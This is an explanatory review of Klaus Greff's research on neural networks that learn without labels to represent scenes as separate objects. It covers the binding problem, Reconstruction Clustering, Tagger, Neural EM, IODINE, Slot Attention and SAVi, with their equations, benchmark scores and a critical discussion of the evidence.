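# Klaus Greff's research on neural networks that learn to represent scenes as separate objects

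## What problem was Greff trying to solve, and what counts as an object?

Unsupervised object learning is a branch of machine learning in which neural networks learn to divide an image or video into objects and describe each one separately. Most systems that find objects in pictures learn from human annotations such as class names, boxes and outlines, but these networks learn from the pixels alone.

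Klaus Greff wrote a doctoral thesis on neural networks that learn to represent scenes as separate objects, *Towards Unsupervised Multi-Object Perception in Neural Networks* (2022), under Jürgen Schmidhuber at IDSIA, an AI laboratory in Lugano, Switzerland. Greff had joined Google by 2020, and BIFOLD's undated profile of Greff lists Google DeepMind as the affiliation.

In this work, an *object representation* is a vector (a list of numbers) that describes one object in a scene and carries no information about the others. A *slot* is one of K interchangeable places in a network, each meant to hold one object representation.

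### The binding problem

The binding problem is the difficulty a neural network has in keeping the features of one object together and separate from those of other objects. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) gives the example of a network that describes a picture by switching on features, one for each colour and one for each kind of fruit. A red apple switches on "red" and "apple", and a green pear switches on "green" and "pear". A picture of both switches on all four features, but so does a picture of a green apple and a red pear, so we can't tell from the features which colour goes with which fruit. Frank Rosenblatt described a simple form of the problem in 1961, and neuroscientists have long argued over how the brain overcomes it.

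One simple workaround is to give every combination of properties its own feature, so that "red apple" has its own unit. With ten colours, ten shapes and ten positions, that takes 1,000 features instead of 30, and each further property multiplies the number again. It also loses a benefit that Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2015) pointed out in *Binding via Reconstruction Clustering*, which is that a network with separate features for position can register where a circle is even if it has never been shown a circle before.

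Convolutional networks, the standard design for images at the time, can also keep the features of different objects separate when the objects lie well apart, because they apply the same small detectors at every location. This requires computing every detector everywhere, which is reasonable for edges but wasteful for dog faces. Greff, Rasmus and colleagues (2016), in *Tagger*, added that the strategy can fail when objects overlap heavily.

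By 2020, Greff and colleagues had broadened their claim, arguing that the binding problem is why neural networks need large amounts of data, transfer badly to new tasks, and fail under distribution shift, when they are given data that differs from their training data. As evidence, they cited image classifiers that rely more on texture than on shape. They also cited networks that had learned the video game Breakout but failed when the paddle was shifted slightly or a wall was added in the middle of the screen. Other networks struggled to learn whether two shapes are the same. Greff and colleagues argued that neural networks lack compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts, such as a green sphere after seeing only other green objects and spheres of other colours.

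The paper divides the problem into three parts:

- **Segregation** is the step from raw input to separate entities. For images this means perceptual grouping, dividing the pixels into the parts that belong to each object.
- **Representation** means keeping the descriptions of different objects apart inside the network, while using one common format so that the network can compare them.
- **Composition** means relating the objects to one another in order to infer, predict or act. If a circle outweighs a square and a star outweighs the circle, the star outweighs the square, though nobody has put those two on the scales together. The same inference works for any three objects, because "heavier than" is separate from the things it relates.

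This diagnosis is plausible, but the paper is a survey and does not establish it. It contains no experiment showing that repairing binding improves generalisation. Some of the failures also have rival explanations. For example, a classifier may rely on texture because texture predicts the label in its training data. In the abstract of his thesis, Greff claims only that object representations help with "certain kinds of systematic generalization", based on experiments with simple synthetic data.

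Greff and colleagues prefer to have a neural network learn the whole process, rather than build a hybrid in which a network turns the picture into symbols and a conventional program reasons over them. They argue that this takes less engineering for each task, which helps in domains where no expert knowledge is available, and that the levels of a single network can keep adapting to one another, while a hybrid has a rigid interface between its two parts. They also cite the brain as evidence that a system can behave like a symbol manipulator without containing explicit symbols.

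The point about the interface seems the strongest. The paper uses the sentence "The old man the boat" to show how composition and segregation depend on each other. Most readers first take "the old man" as one unit, get stuck at "the boat", and have to go back and regroup the words with "man" as the verb. A front end that has already handed over its symbols cannot regroup them unless its designer builds a channel back. The appeal to the brain is weaker because it shows that some network can do the job but leaves open whether present-day ones can learn to. The authors concede that how to build a general binding mechanism is "less clear", and leave open whether causality or three-dimensional space has to be there from the start.

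This full statement came after Greff had published Reconstruction Clustering (2015), Tagger (2016), Neural EM (2017) and IODINE (2019), the four models that make up the practical half of the thesis. A preliminary version of the argument, apparently *A Perspective on Objects and Systematic Generalization in Model-Based RL*, went to a workshop in 2019. The order matters for reading the models because, according to the thesis, they address segregation, while in the 2020 paper the expected source of human-like generalisation is composition, a different part of the problem.

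### A definition that needs no labels

A network that isn't told what the objects are needs some other way to find them. In his thesis, Greff starts from the Greeble, a made-up figure from psychology experiments. Someone who has never seen a Greeble can still pick it out from its background and describe its shape and texture. That ability cannot come from labelled examples of Greebles, so it must rest on more general cues.

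In their 2015 paper, Greff and colleagues define an object as a group of pixels that help to predict one another but carry no information about the pixels outside the group. If one corner of a square is corrupted in a picture of a square and some triangles, the rest of the square is enough to restore it, and the triangles don't help. Similarly, in a picture of balloons in front of a forest, anyone can fill in the missing half of a half-covered balloon, but if the whole balloon is covered, the best guess is more forest.

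Greff's definition of an object draws on Gestalt psychology, the school that grew out of Max Wertheimer's work on how people see separate marks as one thing. According to its "laws", people group marks that are close together, similar or symmetrical, that form a closed outline, or that move together. Greff takes up a later proposal that all of these laws are cases of a single principle, that a good whole has a lot of internal redundancy. Mutual predictability expresses that redundancy in a form a network can measure. Psychologists have not agreed on how to quantify the information involved, so his definition is based on one reading of the principle.

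The second half of the definition, taken literally, is too strict for real scenes. A saucer makes a cup more likely, but the two are still separate objects. The 2020 paper therefore says that objects should have strong internal structure and be *largely* independent of their surroundings. It also acknowledges that these two requirements conflict, because smaller pieces are easier to reuse while larger ones capture more of the predictive structure. Many divisions strike a reasonable balance. A house is an object, and so are its roof and its door. The useful division can depend on the task, since someone moving a stack of chairs needs to treat the stack as one object, while someone counting them needs to treat each chair separately. Predictability therefore narrows down the possible divisions but does not determine a single correct one, and a model that finds "the wrong" objects may have found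 a legitimate division that its testers did not have in mind.

### Reconstruction Clustering

Greff's first model turns the definition into a procedure. It treats an image as a *spatial mixture model*, a model in which each pixel is produced by one of K slots. Each slot's object representation yields a prediction for every pixel. The images in this work are black and white, so the prediction is a probability $\mu_{ik}$ that pixel $i$ is lit according to slot $k$. Write $p_{ik}$ for the probability that slot $k$ gives to the pixel's actual value: $\mu_{ik}$ if the pixel is lit, $1-\mu_{ik}$ if it is dark. With all slots equally likely in advance, the probability of the whole image is

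$$p(x) = \prod_{i} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{K}\, p_{ik}.$$

The predictions come from a *denoising autoencoder*. This is a network that squeezes a corrupted image into a vector and then expands the vector into a clean image. Greff and colleagues trained it beforehand on pictures of single objects sprinkled with random black and white dots. To remove such dots, it has to learn which pixels go together. On a new image with several objects, the procedure then runs as follows:

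1. Give every slot a random *mask*. For each pixel, the masks state the share assigned to each slot, and the shares sum to one.
2. Multiply the image by each slot's mask and run the same autoencoder on each of the K partial images. The autoencoder treats the missing pixels as damage and repairs them. This gives each slot a new object representation and a new set of predictions.
3. Reassign every pixel according to how well each slot predicted it.
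4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the masks settle, typically after five to ten rounds.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule, which here reduces to dividing each slot's probability by the total:

$$m_{ik} = \frac{p_{ik}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_{ij}}.$$

Suppose two slots predict that a pixel is lit with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3. If the pixel is lit, the first slot's share is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75 and the second's is 0.25. If it is dark, the slots' probabilities for that outcome are 0.1 and 0.7, so their shares are 0.125 and 0.875. A slot that starts with slightly more of the square will predict the rest of it slightly better, gain more of it in the next round, and so on.

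The procedure resembles expectation maximisation (EM), a standard method for fitting mixture models that alternates between assigning data points to groups and improving the model of each group. It differs at step 2, where true EM would search for the object representations that fit the image best. That search is intractable here, so the procedure uses a single pass through the encoder instead, and the fit is not guaranteed to improve from one round to the next. In practice the procedure settled reliably, though in the thesis Greff calls its mathematical basis "shaky".

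Greff and his colleagues scored the results with adjusted mutual information (AMI), which measures how much information the found grouping gives about the true one. It is corrected for luck, so 0 means chance and 1 means a perfect match. Later papers in the field often use the adjusted Rand index (ARI) instead, which measures how often the two groupings agree on whether a pair of pixels belongs together. ARI also gives 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match, but its scores can't be compared directly with AMI scores.

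The scores exclude background pixels, and later work largely did the same with ARI. Here they also exclude pixels where objects overlap. Excluding the background is reasonable when it is black, because every slot predicts black there and each slot's share of a pixel is close to arbitrary. However, a high score does not show whether a model can distinguish an object from its background, which matters much more when the background is a street.

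The test used six kinds of small artificial images, with 1,000 of each. The table gives the scores of the best network from a search over 100 configurations, first with an autoencoder trained on single objects and then with one trained on scenes with several objects.

| Images | AMI, trained on single objects | AMI, trained on several objects |
|---|---|---|
| Bars (horizontal and vertical lines) | 0.95 | 0.85 |
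| Shapes (three squares or triangles) | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Simple Superposition (two overlapping patterns) | 0.89 | not run |
| Corners (eight corner pieces, four forming a square) | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Multi-MNIST (three handwritten digits) | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| MNIST+Shape (one digit and one shape) | 0.55 | 0.26 |

The right-hand column is the one that matters for Greff's purpose. A training set of single objects is a kind of supervision, because somebody has already separated the objects. Greff and his coauthors call it the last bit of supervision left in the method. Without it, the score falls from 0.93 to 0.78 on Shapes and from 0.55 to a poor 0.26 on MNIST+Shape.

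However, the drop has more than one possible cause. When the autoencoder was trained on full scenes, every slot tended to reconstruct the whole scene, and the masks drifted towards giving each slot an equal share of every pixel. To stop this, the authors switched to hard masks, which assign each pixel entirely to the slot that predicts it best, and ran a new search for settings. The two columns therefore differ in the masks as well as the training data, and no run separates the two effects.

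The Tagger paper gives a third Shapes score for Reconstruction Clustering, 0.61, which matches neither 0.93 nor 0.78. Greff and colleagues do not describe the setup behind it, and the thesis reprints the number without describing it either. The most likely explanation is that they reran the method on Tagger's version of the dataset, which has 20-by-20-pixel images and three shapes in each training image. That would make the comparison fair, because both methods would have trained on the same kind of images, but this is a guess. Using 0.61 instead of 0.78 as the baseline considerably changes the measured improvement over Reconstruction Clustering.

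Greff and his colleagues trained 100 autoencoders for each dataset and found that those better at removing noise were also better at separating objects. This is what we would expect if predictability defines objects, although the relation was far from linear on the two datasets with digits.

They also took an autoencoder trained only on digits and ran it on letters and circles. It grouped the pixels as a person would in some of these images but not in others. The network had mostly learned to group pixels that are close together, with a slight preference for the vertical. Since this kind of network isn't told which pixels are neighbours, it learned the Gestalt law of proximity from the data alone. This is a nice result, but it is based on only a few images, and they didn't report a score for it.

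### What the later models inherited

Greff's later models replaced the autoencoder and moved to richer images, but in the main they kept four assumptions.

The number of slots, K, is fixed before the model processes the image. On Shapes, the mixture model fitted best when K equalled the true number of objects, three, so in principle one could choose K by trying several values and comparing the fits. Greff and colleagues report that this generally worked but failed in some cases.

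Every slot uses the same weights, so all object representations share one format and anything the network learns about one slot applies to the rest. Sharing weights also makes the slots identical at the outset, and they will all describe the same thing unless something makes them differ. Reconstruction Clustering does this with random starting masks.

Greff's approach treats objects as independent of one another and uses only one level of grouping. Greff and colleagues acknowledged both limitations as early as 2016, writing that independence is "unrealistic in many cases" and that a single level does not reflect the hierarchical structure of the world. They gave the example of driving through a town. On the road it is useful to treat all the buildings as one group, but finding an address requires separating the houses, and going inside one requires dividing it further. They suggested letting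 the slots share a top layer and feeding the output of one grouping network into another.

In the thesis, Greff also concedes that Neural EM and Reconstruction Clustering, but not Tagger, assume a different kind of independence. In those two models, the prior probability that a pixel belongs to a slot doesn't depend on what the slot contains, so a slot that represents a balloon is no more likely in advance to be assigned balloon-shaped regions. Greff calls this "clearly unrealistic" and gives it as one reason both models worked only on white objects against a black background.

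## How do Tagger, Neural EM and IODINE find objects without labels?

Reconstruction Clustering trains its autoencoder before grouping begins, so a bad grouping never changes the autoencoder's weights. Greff's next three models learn from the grouping itself. They keep the cycle of predicting pixels and reassigning them, but each learns a different part of it.

### Tagger

Tagger (2016) uses one neural network for the whole cycle. Greff and colleagues corrupt an image, for instance by flipping each black or white pixel with a probability of 0.2, and train the network to restore the original. The network runs once per slot with the same weights, and each run produces a prediction for every pixel and a mask. The restored image is the sum of the slots' predictions, weighted by their masks.

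The masks start out random, and the network improves them over a few rounds, three in training and five in testing. In each round it receives four inputs for each slot:

- the slot's previous prediction
- its previous mask
- the remaining error, which is the gap between the corrupted image and the prediction, weighted by the mask
- the share of each pixel that Bayes' rule would give the slot, as in Reconstruction Clustering

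Bayes' rule now supplies only one of the network's four inputs, and the network can learn when to deviate from the rule's result. The network can therefore assign a square region to a slot that contains a square, even where noise makes individual pixels misleading.

Tagger learns only by comparing its restored image with the clean one. Separating the objects helps it restore the image, because only pixels of the same object help to predict one another. Tagger can therefore learn from scenes with several objects, something Reconstruction Clustering did poorly.

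On Shapes, Greff reports a median AMI of 0.58 after the first round and 0.79 after the fifth. The score rose by 0.18, to 0.97, when the team replaced batch normalisation with layer normalisation. Both are standard ways of rescaling the signals inside a network. Tagger's earlier score of 0.79 was also 0.18 higher than the 0.61 that the paper gives for Reconstruction Clustering. Changing the normalisation, which has nothing to do with grouping, therefore mattered as much as the new method, so AMI differences of this size are weak evidence of which idea is better.

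The harder test measures whether grouping helps with a task. Each image shows two handwritten digits filled with wavy textures on a textured background, with one digit covering much of the other. The network first learns to remove noise without labels, then gets two extra layers and learns to identify both digits. Random guessing gives an error of 80%.

| Network | Error with 1,000 labels | Error with 50,000 labels |
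|---|---|---|
| Tagger | 24.9% | 7.9% |
| Ladder network | 68.5% | 41.1% |
| Convolutional network | 79.1% | 12.6% |
| Plain fully connected network | 79.4% | 55.2% |

The Ladder network is the most informative comparison. It is an autoencoder with extra links that carry detail from each layer of the encoder to the matching layer of the decoder, and Tagger uses the same design, with the same layer sizes, inside its grouping cycle. Tagger did better with 1,000 labels than the Ladder network did with 50,000. The convolutional network's 79.1% is less informative because it learned only from the 1,000 labelled images, while the other two also used the remaining 49,000 without labels. The comparison is fairer with 50,000 labels, and Tagger still did better than the convolutional network, although nothing in Tagger's design indicates which pixels are neighbours. When the image contained only one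 digit, Tagger no longer did better (4.0% against 3.9%), as we would expect if grouping is responsible for its advantage.

Tagger's gain over the Ladder network may also come from its extra computation. It processes each image for four slots over several rounds, and none of the baselines had a comparable amount of computation. The task is hard even for people. In an informal test with five people, the best performers had an error rate of about 30% on the two-digit images and took over 30 seconds for each.

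Tagger's main weakness is that it doesn't represent each object in a single vector. The Ladder network's links let detail bypass the narrow middle layers, so the information is spread across all the layers, as Greff concedes. Tagger can show where an object is, but it has no compact description of the object to pass to a network that compares objects or predicts their movements.

### Neural EM

*Neural Expectation Maximization* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2017) starts from that vector, written $z_k$ for slot $k$. A decoder network, shared by all slots, turns each vector into a prediction $\mu_{ik}$ for every pixel $i$. The masks again come from Bayes' rule, but Neural EM improves each vector by calculating which direction to move it, instead of taking a new one from an encoder.

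Suppose that pixel values scatter around the prediction in a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with fixed variance $\sigma^2$. The log-probability of pixel $i$ under slot $k$ is then $-(x_i-\mu_{ik})^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant. Expectation maximisation weights these terms by the masks and adds them up:

$$Q = -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{k} m_{ik}\,(x_i-\mu_{ik})^2 + \text{constant}.$$

Now hold the masks fixed. The vector $z_k$ affects $Q$ only through the predictions of its own slot, so the chain rule gives

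$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial z_k} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i} m_{ik}\,(x_i-\mu_{ik})\,\frac{\partial \mu_{ik}}{\partial z_k}, \qquad z_k \leftarrow z_k + \eta\,\frac{\partial Q}{\partial z_k},$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. (The paper prints the bracket with the opposite sign, which would make the fit worse.) Each pixel influences the vector in proportion to its error and to the slot's share of it. If a pixel has the value 1 and the slot predicts 0.6, the pixel counts for 0.36 when the slot's share is 0.9, but only for 0.04 when the share is 0.1. With a small enough step size, the procedure is certain to converge to a local optimum, a guarantee that Reconstruction Clustering lacked.

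So far the decoder is fixed, but it has to learn what objects look like because its weights determine which pixels are grouped together. Writing out, or "unrolling", 15 rounds of the cycle gives a single long computation that works like a deep network with the same weights in every layer. Both halves of the cycle are differentiable, so we can use backpropagation, the usual training method for neural networks, to calculate how each decoder weight affected the final grouping and adjust it. The decoder is therefore trained as part of the same grouping procedure in which it will be used.

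Training also needs a loss, a number that measures how bad the result is. Leaving out a constant, van Steenkiste (2020), in *Learning Structured Neural Representations for Visual Reasoning Tasks*, writes it as

$$L = -\sum_{i,k} m_{ik}\log p_{ik} \;+\; \sum_{i,k}(1-m_{ik})\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(x_i)\,\|\,p(x_i\mid\mu_{ik})\,\big],$$

where $p_{ik}$ is again the probability that slot $k$ gives to the pixel's actual value. The first term penalises a slot for predicting its own pixels badly. On its own, this would leave the slot free to predict anything at all for the other pixels, and its vector could fill up with information about other objects. The second term prevents that. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the slot's prediction departs from a default value $p(x_i)$, which is black for the shapes. A slot keeps its loss low by predicting its own object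 and plain black everywhere else. This builds the definition of an object representation into the loss.

The loss also lets a slot reduce its penalty for a pixel by predicting that pixel worse, because the slot then loses its share of the pixel. Greff and colleagues prevented this by ignoring the masks' contribution when they calculated the weight changes.

They also built a recurrent version, which replaces the calculated gradient step with an update that the network learns. The unrolled procedure already resembles K copies of a recurrent network, which updates an internal state step by step, with $z_k$ as the state and the masked error as the input. Learning the update gives up the guarantee of convergence, but on static images of three shapes the AMI rose from 0.475 to 0.826. The strict version's 0.475 is below every Shapes score reported for Reconstruction Clustering, although the set-ups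 differ. The theory seems to have been more useful as a plan for a network than as an algorithm to run. The recurrent version's score is close to Tagger's 0.79 without layer normalisation, and Tagger has about twenty times as many parameters.

A recurrent network can also process video, with one update per frame. Greff and colleagues trained it to predict the next frame of sequences in which shapes drift and bounce off the walls. The AMI was 0.970 with three shapes and 0.878 with five, even though five shapes often overlap in such small images. Movement is a strong cue here, as the Gestalt laws would suggest. Grouping also helped the network predict the next frame, which it did much better with five slots than with one.

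The experiment also made K easier to choose, because it suggested that too many slots are safer than too few. For three shapes, training with five slots gave an AMI of 0.997, compared with 0.970 for exactly three. Greff and colleagues report that the network leaves the spare slots empty, but these may still affect the result, since removing two slots after training lowered the score to 0.914. Using three slots for five shapes gave only 0.614, although no division into three groups could have matched five shapes perfectly.

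van Steenkiste, Greff and colleagues (2018), in *Relational Neural Expectation Maximization*, added interactions between objects: for each pair of slots, the network calculates how one object affects the other and how much weight to give that effect. On videos of bouncing balls, it predicted the movements better than networks without such a mechanism.

None of these versions handled colour well. In a black-and-white image, predicting white at a pixel shows both where the object is and what it looks like. In a colour image, location and appearance are separate, but Neural EM has to represent both with the predicted value alone. *Spatial Mixture Models with Learnable Deep Priors for Perceptual Grouping* (2019) describes the underlying restriction, that a slot's share is the same at every pixel before the comparison with the image.

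### IODINE

Greff, Lopez Kaufman and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Object Representation Learning with Iterative Variational Inference*, removed this restriction. Their model, IODINE, comes from Greff's time at DeepMind. Its decoder turns each slot's vector into an appearance, which is a colour $\mu_{ik}$ for every pixel, and a score for how strongly the pixel belongs to the slot. A softmax, which makes the scores positive and scales them to sum to one across the slots, converts them into masks $m_{ik}$. The probability of the image is then

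$$p(x\mid z) = \prod_{i}\sum_{k=1}^{K} m_{ik}\,\mathcal{N}(x_i;\,\mu_{ik},\,\sigma^2),$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the Gaussian density. Reconstruction Clustering had $1/K$ in place of $m_{ik}$. Now the vector itself determines the region as well as the appearance. Tagger could also link content and region, but IODINE does it with one compact vector per object.

IODINE still has to find the vectors for a given image. It builds on the variational autoencoder, whose encoder produces a Gaussian distribution over vectors instead of a single vector. An ordinary variational autoencoder computes this distribution in one forward pass, which isn't enough for IODINE.

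An object's appearance and its mask depend on each other. To work out a ball's colour, the network has to know which pixels belong to the ball, and it identifies those pixels partly by their colour.

The right content for each slot also depends on what is in the others, because any slot can account for any pixel, and once one does, the others don't have to.

Finally, the order of the slots is arbitrary. A scene with a ball and a cube can be described equally well with the ball in the first slot or the second. With seven slots there are 5,040 possible orders. A network that had to output one Gaussian per slot in a single pass would have no basis for choosing an order, and would tend to put a blend of ball and cube in both slots.

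IODINE therefore starts from a learned guess and corrects it repeatedly. Write $\lambda_k$ for the mean and spread of the current estimate for slot $k$. Each round draws a vector from the estimate and then updates the estimate:

$$z_k^{(t)} \sim q_{\lambda}\big(z_k^{(t)}\mid x\big), \qquad \lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)} + f_\phi\big(z_k^{(t)},\,x,\,a_k\big).$$

The refinement network $f_\phi$ has the same weights for every slot. Its extra inputs $a_k$ include the slot's current appearance and mask. They also include gradients, which indicate how changing the slot would improve the fit, and so what the other slots have left unexplained. The slots affect one another only through these inputs. In one example, two slots both began with the same large cylinder but settled on different objects a few rounds later.

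The idea grew out of Neural EM. Van Steenkiste points out that Neural EM's recurrent version had already replaced the gradient step with a learned one, and that IODINE formalizes this by treating the vectors as random variables. The training loss combines the misfit to the image with a penalty on the information in the vectors, and gives later rounds more weight. The models in the main tests were trained with five rounds, and the grouping usually changed little after the first three to five.

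Greff and colleagues compared IODINE with MONet, a model that Burgess and colleagues, also at DeepMind, had published a few months earlier. They scored the models by adjusted Rand index (ARI) on foreground pixels, averaged over five training runs.

| Images | IODINE | MONet | Relational Neural EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR6 (rendered scenes with three to six solid objects) | 0.988 | 0.962 | could not handle colour |
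| Multi-dSprites (two to five flat coloured shapes) | 0.767 | 0.904 | could not handle colour |
| Multi-dSprites in black and white | 0.648 | not reported | 0.685 |
| Shapes | 0.910 | not reported | 0.776 |
| Tetris (three coloured pieces) | 0.992 | not reported | could not handle colour |

The main advance in this table is from white shapes to coloured, shaded solids that partly hide one another. Tagger is not in the table because it has no explicit object representations and, without a redesign, would have needed about 600 million weights for the CLEVR images.

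IODINE scored slightly higher than MONet on CLEVR6 but much lower on Multi-dSprites, where its outlines were blurred for reasons that Greff and colleagues could not explain. They call the comparison preliminary. They also chose each model's settings by its ARI, so they used the true masks to select the models, though not to train them.

MONet separates one object at a time and never returns to it, while IODINE starts with a rough division of the whole image and refines it. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Object Representations for Video Sequences* (2020) treats this as the essential difference, since both models generate images in the same way. MONet also has a separate network for drawing masks, which doesn't have to compress each outline into a small vector. That may be why it handled the flat shapes better, though nobody tested this. MONet needs less computation and memory, and Greff and colleagues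 themselves consider it the simpler choice for single, unambiguous images no more complex than CLEVR.

Another experiment suggests that IODINE's success depends on its decoder as well as its account of what an object is. The decoder copies a slot's vector to every pixel position, appends the position's coordinates, and computes the colour and mask from the result. When Greff and colleagues replaced it with a more conventional decoder, which builds the image from a coarse grid, the ARI on CLEVR6 fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The model still separated objects from the background, but it often put several objects into one slot or the same object into several slots. With the original decoder, a single linear layer could also predict an object's colour, shape, size and position from its vector, but with the replacement, it predicted shape and size no better than it did from the representation of an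 ordinary variational autoencoder.

Greff and colleagues warn that they had barely tuned the replacement decoder, so better settings might recover much of the lost performance. Still, the likelihood and the refinement procedure stayed the same, and if mutual predictability were enough to pick out objects, changing the decoder should not have mattered so much. The original decoder probably favours smooth regions with a definite position, which suits spheres, cubes and cylinders.

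The random draws let IODINE find different valid ways to divide an ambiguous image into objects. Greff and colleagues gave it an arrangement of Tetris blocks that three different sets of pieces could have produced. Repeated runs ended in different valid divisions, and occasionally in an invalid one. MONet's procedure has no random element, so it gives the same division every time. IODINE chooses between the valid divisions by chance, because it has no input specifying the task, which determines which division is useful. Greff and colleagues suggest that the repeated corrections would be a natural place to add such an input.

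## How far have Slot Attention and the video models come on real footage?

IODINE worked well on rendered spheres and cubes, but not on photographs. When Greff trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it mostly grouped regions of similar colour instead of objects. It also failed on the textured digits that Tagger had handled, reproducing the background but missing most of the digits. IODINE still separated the objects in a greyscale version of CLEVR, so colour isn't necessary, but it seems to be a strong cue in the early rounds.

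Greff partly blamed the data, because ImageNet probably doesn't show objects in enough different poses, positions and lighting for a model to learn from scratch what an object is. He expected video to help, since an object's parts move together and its appearance changes smoothly. IODINE can process video by taking a new frame in each round, and in a small test each slot kept representing the same object from frame to frame.

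Memory was the obstacle, because training requires storing the intermediate results of the decoder and the refinement network for every slot in every round. Memory use therefore grows with the number of slots times the number of rounds. On graphics cards with 12 GB of memory, Greff could train on at most 16 frames, with four videos at a time.

### Slot Attention

Other researchers, most of them at Google, found a way to fill the slots with less computation. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced the component that most later slot models use. Greff was not an author, though Locatello and his colleagues thank him for discussions.

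IODINE has to decode every slot in every round. Slot Attention compares the slots with image features instead, and needs a decoder only once, at the end:

1. A convolutional network turns the image into N feature vectors $x_i$, each of which describes a small region and its position.
2. The K slots $s_j$ start as random draws from a single Gaussian distribution, whose mean and spread the network learns.
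3. Each slot gets a score for each feature vector. A softmax turns the scores into shares, which sum to one across the slots.
4. Each slot computes an average of the features, weighted by its shares.
5. A small recurrent network, the same for every slot, combines this average with the slot's previous content.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat, for three rounds in training.

In symbols, steps 3 to 5 are

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp\big(k(x_i)\cdot q(s_j)/\sqrt{D}\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}\exp\big(k(x_i)\cdot q(s_l)/\sqrt{D}\big)},\qquad u_j=\frac{\sum_i a_{ij}\,v(x_i)}{\sum_i a_{ij}},\qquad s_j\leftarrow \mathrm{GRU}(s_j,u_j),$$

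where $k$, $q$ and $v$ are learned linear maps into a space with $D$ dimensions, and GRU (gated recurrent unit) is a standard recurrent network.

The first formula has the same form as the Bayes' rule step in Reconstruction Clustering. If a feature vector has scores of 2 and 1 for two slots, the slots' shares of it are 0.73 and 0.27. Ordinary attention normalises over the inputs instead, so two slots can describe the same object.

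Greff's models assign a pixel to the slot that predicts it best, whereas Slot Attention assigns a feature to the slot it most resembles in a learned space. Mutual predictability affects Slot Attention only through the training loss, the squared error of the reconstructed image.

Slot Attention takes much less memory and time to train than IODINE. On the same type of graphics card, it could train on 64 images at a time, compared with four for IODINE. Training on CLEVR6 with eight cards took about 24 hours instead of about seven days. Its grouping was at least as good. Its ARI matched IODINE's on CLEVR6 and was 0.913 on Multi-dSprites, compared with 0.767 for IODINE. However, Locatello and colleagues kept IODINE's decoder and loss, and they expected the same trouble with complicated backgrounds and textures.

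### SAVi

*Conditional Object-Centric Learning from Video* (Kipf, Elsayed and colleagues, 2021) extended Slot Attention to video with a model called SAVi. Greff is the paper's last author, a position that usually goes to a senior researcher. For each frame, SAVi uses Slot Attention to update its slots from the image. A second network, in which the slots exchange information, then predicts their state in the next frame, and the next update starts from this prediction.

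On CATER, a set of videos of simple moving shapes, SAVi reached an ARI of 0.928 without supervision. Slot Attention, applied to each frame separately, scored 0.073. For video, ARI treats an object's mask over the whole clip as one group, so a model loses points whenever an object changes slots.

Harder tests need realistic video with known masks, which are very laborious to draw by hand. *Kubric* (Greff, Belletti and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that generates such video. It simulates the physics of colliding objects and renders the result, so the exact masks, movements and distances are known for every pixel. Kubric generated the MOVi test sets. Kipf and colleagues used two early ones: MOVi, with plain shapes, and MOVi++, with 1,028 scanned household objects in front of about 380 photographic backgrounds.

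On MOVi++, SAVi failed when it was trained to reproduce the colours of each frame. Its slots, like those of two earlier video models, settled on fixed patches or stripes of the image. Kipf and colleagues therefore made two changes.

The first change was to make SAVi predict *optical flow*, the movement of each pixel from one frame to the next, though its input is still ordinary frames. A patterned shoe has many colours but moves as one thing, so grouping by colour no longer helps. The second change was to give the model hints about the first frame. Each object's bounding box, centre point or mask sets the starting content of one slot.

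The table below compares variants of the design on MOVi++. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) is the area shared by the predicted and true masks, divided by the total area they cover together, averaged over objects. Unlike the ARI used here, it penalises masks that spill into the background and slots that don't follow the object in their hint.

| Version of SAVi | Part of video scored | ARI | mIoU |
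|---|---|---|---|
| Hints as boxes | First six frames | 0.820 | 0.543 |
| Same, without the network that predicts the next state | First six frames | 0.830 | 0.447 |
| Same, with attention normalised over inputs | First six frames | 0.783 | 0.114 |
| Hints as boxes | Full video | 0.774 | 0.459 |
| Hints as centre points | Full video | 0.783 | 0.435 |
| Hints as masks | Full video | 0.704 | 0.430 |

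Giving the model a single point per object as a hint works about as well as giving it a full mask. The point can be off by up to about 20% of the average object's size before performance suffers. Without any hints, the adjusted Rand index (ARI) was only 0.476.

Flow mattered at least as much. Kipf and colleagues report that without it, SAVi found no meaningful objects on MOVi++ even with boxes, but they give no score in the text. Flow estimated by another unsupervised network worked almost as well as exact flow from the simulator. Flow alone did not separate the objects well, since clustering it directly, starting from the true object centres, gave an ARI of 0.326.

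The gap between ARI and mIoU shows that SAVi separates objects from one another much better than it draws their outlines.

Training SAVi to predict flow made grouping possible on textured scenes, but it also made the object representations less informative, which bears directly on Greff's aim. On the simpler MOVi videos, Kipf and colleagues trained a small network to read each object's colour, shape and material from its slot. The network was right 54.6% of the time when SAVi had learned to predict flow, and 85.7% when it had learned to reproduce colours. Guessing would give about 32%. A red ball and a blue ball that move alike have the same flow, so storing their colour does little to help SAVi predict flow. Kipf and colleagues suggest predicting both flow and colour, but they did not test this.

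### Is a model with flow and hints still unsupervised?

Kipf and colleagues call the approach weakly supervised. They concede that flow provides part of the answer on their test sets, where every object moves and the background stays still, because it separates objects from the background, though not from one another. But flow needs no human labels if another network estimates it.

The hints are harder to justify, since somebody has to mark the objects in the first frame. Kipf and colleagues argue that "object" is ambiguous, and that a hint specifies whether the model should track a part or a whole. In one of their videos, which shows a toy made of two green fists, SAVi tracks both fists in a single slot when given one box around them, and in separate slots when given two boxes. It likewise tracks the screen and base of a laptop separately, although the training data treated every laptop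 as one object.

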